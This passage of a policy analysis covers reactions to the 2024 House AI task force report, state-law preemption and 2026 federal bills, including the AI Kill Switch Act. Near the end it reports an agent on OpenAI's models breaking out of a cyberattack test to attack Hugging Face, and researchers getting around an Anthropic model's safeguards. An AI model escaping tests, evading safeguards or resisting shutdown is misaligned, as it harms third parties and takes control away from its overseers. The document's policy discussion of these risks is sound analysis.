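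The task force's reply to people who wanted more was that the report was "only the first step". That would have been more persuasive if the Senate's roadmap had not come out seven months earlier. Kudrin and colleagues thought the House report went further than the roadmap, which they recall critics had faulted for its lack of specific proposals. Damon Hewitt, the president of the Lawyers' Committee, was pleased with the report too, but he concluded that it was time to act, since both chambers had now studied the subject. He was in more of a hurry than Obernolte. He said there was "not a moment to lose" and wanted Congress to move immediately to comprehensive legislation such as the AI Civil Rights Act, a Senate bill against discrimination by algorithms.

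Alexandra Reeve Givens, president of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights nonprofit, praised the report's discussion of bias and privacy and then addressed the incoming Trump administration. She pointed out that in 2020 Congress had passed a law requiring the White House budget office to issue binding guidance on how agencies use AI. The report continued the bipartisan interest behind that law, so she could cite it to defend existing rules whether or not Congress passed new ones.

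Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) agreed with the other civil rights groups about discrimination. He wanted more concrete action and also supported the AI Civil Rights Act. But he praised the task force for concentrating on "demonstrable" harms and for its caution about deepfakes, digital identity and open models. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute had also praised the focus on demonstrable harms. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce had in effect done the same when it approved of matching rules to risk in *U.S. Chamber Applauds Bipartisan House Task Force Report on AI* (2024). Fazlullah's worries about bias were much like Venzke's, but she thought the report's central mistake was waiting for harms to appear.

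The ACLU's position fits its long defense of free speech. A broad law against AI-generated deception could easily cover parody, and a rule against publishing open models would restrict what people may share. Chilson worried mainly that acting on speculation would hold back useful technology. He thought the focus on demonstrable harms supported filling gaps sector by sector, whereas Venzke said that AI systems were harming people "right now" through discrimination and surveillance, and considered that reason enough to legislate.

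Venzke also saw that someone has to collect the evidence. He linked the report to a recommendation from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, that the government build the capacity to monitor and assess harms from AI. Without that capacity, a harm could go on for years with nobody able to demonstrate it.

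## State laws and advanced AI after the release

States had started to regulate AI while Congress was still studying it. In 2024 Colorado enacted a law that placed duties on developers of "high-risk" systems. Fox News' *Government officials weigh benefits and risks of artificial intelligence* called it the first comprehensive AI legislation. California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on the most powerful models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Thierer counted more than 700 state AI measures under consideration in December 2024. The task force left open whether Congress should override any of them.

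### One recommendation on state laws

Obernolte had given the impression that the report would cover preemption in more depth. At an event on 4 December 2024, he warned that 50 different sets of rules on what AI companies could deploy would be "destructive to innovation" and very harmful to entrepreneurs, Nextgov reported. He thought the states should still regulate certain uses of AI, and he seemed to have in mind a dividing line between federal and state authority. Nextgov expected the report to highlight preemption.

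The chapter published thirteen days later has no such line. Its five key findings are that preemption is a tool Congress could use for various purposes, that it raises complex legal and policy issues, that it can set floors or ceilings, that it can take several forms, and that the definitions in a preemptive law must suit its purpose. The only recommendation is to study the rules that already apply to AI in each sector. Members who wanted to override every state AI law and members who wanted to override none could both accept the findings and the recommendation.

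The finding about floors and ceilings describes the main choice, which is whether states may set stricter rules than Congress does. Suppose Congress required AI companies to report serious incidents within fifteen days. California could shorten the deadline to three days if the federal rule were a floor, but no state could shorten it if the rule were a ceiling.

Thierer had urged the task force to choose a ceiling when he testified at one of its closed sessions. He told Frazier and colleagues that he got "a very icy reception". He said Obernolte had wanted some kind of preemption from the start and Lieu "kind of gets this", but hardly anyone else was interested. Thierer had also read nearly all of the AI bills then before Congress and could not remember one that mentioned preemption. He called the decision to recommend only a study "chickening out". This is one disappointed witness's account,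 but it is consistent with the chapter. If the two chairs were the most sympathetic members, the others were probably the reason the task force went no further.

Thierer feared that the omission could make the report's other good recommendations "irrelevant", according to his statement in the collection by Iyer and Hendrix. The task force wanted Congress to move slowly, but he was right that states may not do the same. He expected Connecticut and Texas to consider laws like Colorado's, and a company that sells one product nationwide may have to build it to meet the strictest state's rules. But "irrelevant" goes too far, since the recommendations on research, education and the government's own use of AI hardly depend on state law.

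Castro, of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, wanted much the same outcome as Thierer but viewed the chapter more favorably. He thought it highlighted the benefits of replacing the patchwork of state laws with one national framework. The chapter may well have described those benefits, but the task force did not recommend the framework.

Venzke of the ACLU wanted federal law to set minimum standards that states could exceed. He called the states "laboratories of democracy" and said others could learn from their laws, even if those laws may be imperfect. He warned that overbroad preemption would "calcify" policy. Fazlullah of Common Sense Media also asked for federal minimum standards and support for state efforts.

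Thierer complained that state laws contradict each other, which costs small companies most, and that many are too strict because they would make companies assess their algorithms before using them. A federal ceiling would deal with the contradictions however strict Congress made it, but it would satisfy his second complaint only if Congress also chose lenient rules.

A ceiling also depends on Congress to keep it up to date. Thierer acknowledged that state officials justified their bills by calling Congress a "dysfunctional mess", and answered that Congress had created a national framework for the internet in the 1990s. That is a fair precedent, but a mistake in a ceiling would last until Congress corrected it, and no state could try anything better in the meantime. Because AI changes so fast, this seems the best argument for a floor.

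Tatiana Rice, who followed US legislation for the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told Fox News that federal "soft law" standards, meaning guidance that nobody has to follow, could work alongside state efforts. If Colorado and Connecticut both told companies to test their systems by the same federal method, a company could run the tests once, and Congress would not have to override either state's law.

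### From a moratorium to a three-year pause

In 2025 Republicans tried to override state AI laws first and leave federal rules for later. The House passed a budget bill in May that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove this moratorium from the bill. The margin somewhat overstates the opposition, because the moratorium's supporters had given up after a compromise collapsed. Still, the moratorium was hard to defend, even to people who disliked the patchwork of state laws, because the bill offered nothing to replace them.

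President Trump then issued an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025. The next day Lieu's office replied that "only Congress can establish" a national framework that preempts state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu said that month that federal rules could displace state ones once Congress set a "reasonable standard", but he did not want state laws "replaced with nothing". Thierer had apparently understood Lieu's position correctly a year earlier.

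Obernolte and Trahan released the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act as a discussion draft on 4 June 2026. In exchange for barring states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, the bill would require large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. It would also write existing federal AI programs into law, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*.

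The limit to "development" is close to Obernolte's position in December 2024, when he conceded that states should regulate some uses of AI. A state could presumably still tell hospitals when they may rely on an AI diagnosis. But the boundary between development and use is hard to draw. If a state forbade chatbots to encourage self-harm in children, it would be regulating a use, yet the developer might have to train the model differently to comply.

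The draft also departs from the task force's advice to study existing rules, and goes straight to a decision about them. It is about as long as the report itself, which makes it hard to describe as one of Obernolte's "bite-sized pieces". The three-year limit is more incremental, because Congress would have to revisit the question. These comparisons do not show that the sponsors worked from the report. According to Ripon Advance, Obernolte said the proposal reflected bipartisan negotiations. He and Trahan published it to collect comments before introducing a bill.

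House Democrats rejected the bill within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), which also described a revolt among labor unions and consumer advocates. The earlier moratorium, which offered nothing to replace the state laws, had failed in the Senate, and this shorter pause met opposition in the House even though it came with federal duties.

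In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill than the June draft. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan published a section-by-section outline that would instead keep state laws that protect people more and preempt weaker ones, "to create a federal floor".

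By then Democrats had won control of the next House. Lieu told Bloomberg Government on 9 November that he would reject a bill that barred states from going beyond federal standards. He also asked industry whether it would rather have the federal government set the rules or "50 states". The question was a good way to draw companies into negotiations, but a federal minimum would not free them from state rules, because California could still set stricter ones. Thierer would presumably regard that as the same patchwork of state laws with federal rules added.

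### What the task force said about advanced AI

Open models were at the center of the argument about dangerous AI in 2024. Once a developer has published a model's parameters, it can't take them back, and other people can remove the safeguards. The task force found that open models encourage innovation and competition, and that there was limited evidence at the time for restricting them. It recommended attention to demonstrable harms and physical threats. It also wanted an evaluation of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. The fear is that a model could help someone make a weapon they could not have made alone.

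Mozilla (2024), which makes the open-source Firefox browser and had given the task force its views, agreed that the evidence did not justify restricting open models. It compared the finding with a July 2024 report from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA). Thierer praised the NTIA for taking "marginal risk" seriously, meaning the danger an open model adds to what people can already do with closed models, search engines and textbooks. This is a sensible way to measure the danger, but the answer can change with each new model, so the finding of "limited evidence" applies only to the models of December 2024.

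The task force also used the phrase "speculative harms", but it was writing about synthetic content such as deepfakes. It may not have meant the phrase to cover weapons or AI that escapes human control.

Chilson of the Abundance Institute came close to doing that. He approved of the report's focus on demonstrable harms and credited the task force with rejecting alarmist "AI doom" scenarios. Thierer also disliked such scenarios, which he said had "no basis in reality", but he did not find a rejection of them in the report. He thought the task force had left a lot ambiguous about AI safety. In particular, it said little about export controls or capping the computing power developers may use.

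The Center for AI Policy, a Washington research and advocacy group that worked on catastrophic risks, commended the report and welcomed its support for standards, evaluations and research. Iyer and Hendrix printed only this favorable part of its statement. The group also had "serious reservations". It noted that the task force used the word "catastrophic" only once, in a footnote, and did not discuss the risk of advanced AI agents escaping human control. In its view, the task force's discussion of CBRN weapons rested on an implicit assumption that AI would never be able to coach terrorists or rogue states effectively.

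The last complaint seems unfair, because there is little point in evaluating a risk already ruled out. The complaint about agents is much stronger, and it also counts against Chilson's reading, since the task force could hardly have rejected a scenario it did not discuss. Thierer's description is the most accurate of the three.

The Center for AI Policy accepted that AI needed a "risk-based approach", but wanted a new regulator, which it called the Frontier AI Administration. The group agreed with the task force that existing rules might not cover some new AI threats, but complained that the report did not explain how or when Congress would create new rules.

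Lieu confirmed part of this criticism in June 2025, when he said the task force had not discussed general-purpose agents. The omission is understandable, since companies had barely begun to sell them in 2024, but it makes the report weak evidence for either side in later arguments about agents.

### Audits and a kill switch

The 2026 draft went well beyond evaluations and would require audits twice a year of the leading AI companies, which Tech Times listed as OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. One AI safety group still thought the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

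The FRONTIER Act addresses this part separately. According to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026), it proposes audits and transparency reports for frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models. A stand-alone bill on one problem is closer to the task force's method than the June draft was. Auditors would need the kind of tests and standards that the task force wanted the AI Safety Institute to develop.

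But the audits do not fit easily with sectoral regulation. Obernolte had used his pacemaker example to argue that rules should depend on how a model is used. His own bill departs from that approach by putting duties on the developer before anyone knows what customers will do with the model. There is a good reason for the change, since no regulator of pacemakers or banks is responsible for a model that can help with a cyberattack, and the developer is best placed to test for that ability.

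Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to "throttle, suspend, or shut them down", according to Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence.

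One ground for such an order would be a "loss-of-control scenario". The bill defines this as a model taking a risky action that its developer did not intend, as Rozen (2026) reported in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*. The bill would cover a system only if the computing power to train it cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices and an operator that offers it to others earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

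Companies would report covered incidents to the department within 15 days. A company without a working kill switch could pay up to $2 million a day, and one that defied an emergency order could pay up to $20 million a day. At its maximum, the lower penalty would total $730 million over a year, more than the minimum revenue that brings a system under the bill.

Lieu said that powerful systems can "go rogue" or even resist human intervention, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Two days before he introduced the bill, OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken out of a test and attacked Hugging Face. The test measured how well the models could carry out complex cyberattacks.

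The month before, the Commerce Department had used export controls to restrict two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said the department had learned that Amazon researchers could get around Fable 5's safeguards and use it to find and exploit software flaws. The order applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone until the department lifted the controls a few weeks later. The government had already forced models offline using a law made for a different purpose, and Lieu wanted it to have "clear authority and process" for doing so.

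But his bill might not have covered the Hugging Face attack. It covers only incidents that happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave, and only systems that a company offers to others. Broadband Breakfast pointed out that the attack began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of Homeland Security, would write the detailed rules, but it could not easily extend them beyond the statute's limits. The sponsors will probably have to amend the bill if they want to prevent another attack of this kind.

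Open models pose another difficulty, because a company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers but not the copies other people have downloaded. The revenue test would probably exclude many open models, since their developers often give them away. Congress could follow the task force's advice on open models and still pass the Kill Switch Act, but the government would then have no way to shut down some of the systems that are hardest to recall.

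Compared with the report, the bill is short, deals with one problem and gives the job to an existing department. It differs from the report in addressing loss of control and in requiring a safeguard before anything has gone wrong. The task force's preference for demonstrable harms would have been a fair objection to such a bill in 2024, but that objection is much weaker after the attack on Hugging Face.

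AI safety groups praised the bill. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called it a "commonsense safeguard", and Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said that no existing law guaranteed that companies could shut down a system they had lost control of.

At the end of November 2026, none of the three proposals had become law. The Great American AI Act was still a draft, and Trahan's new outline for a federal floor had no bill text. The Kill Switch Act was before the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it in the lame duck session, the weeks between the election and the new Congress in January. Sponsors have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

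On 18 November House Democrats elected Lieu chair of their caucus, the fourth-highest post in their leadership, which will give him more say over what the House takes up next. He was also drafting a separate bill on AI testing, auditing and disclosure that would set its own federal minimum standards.
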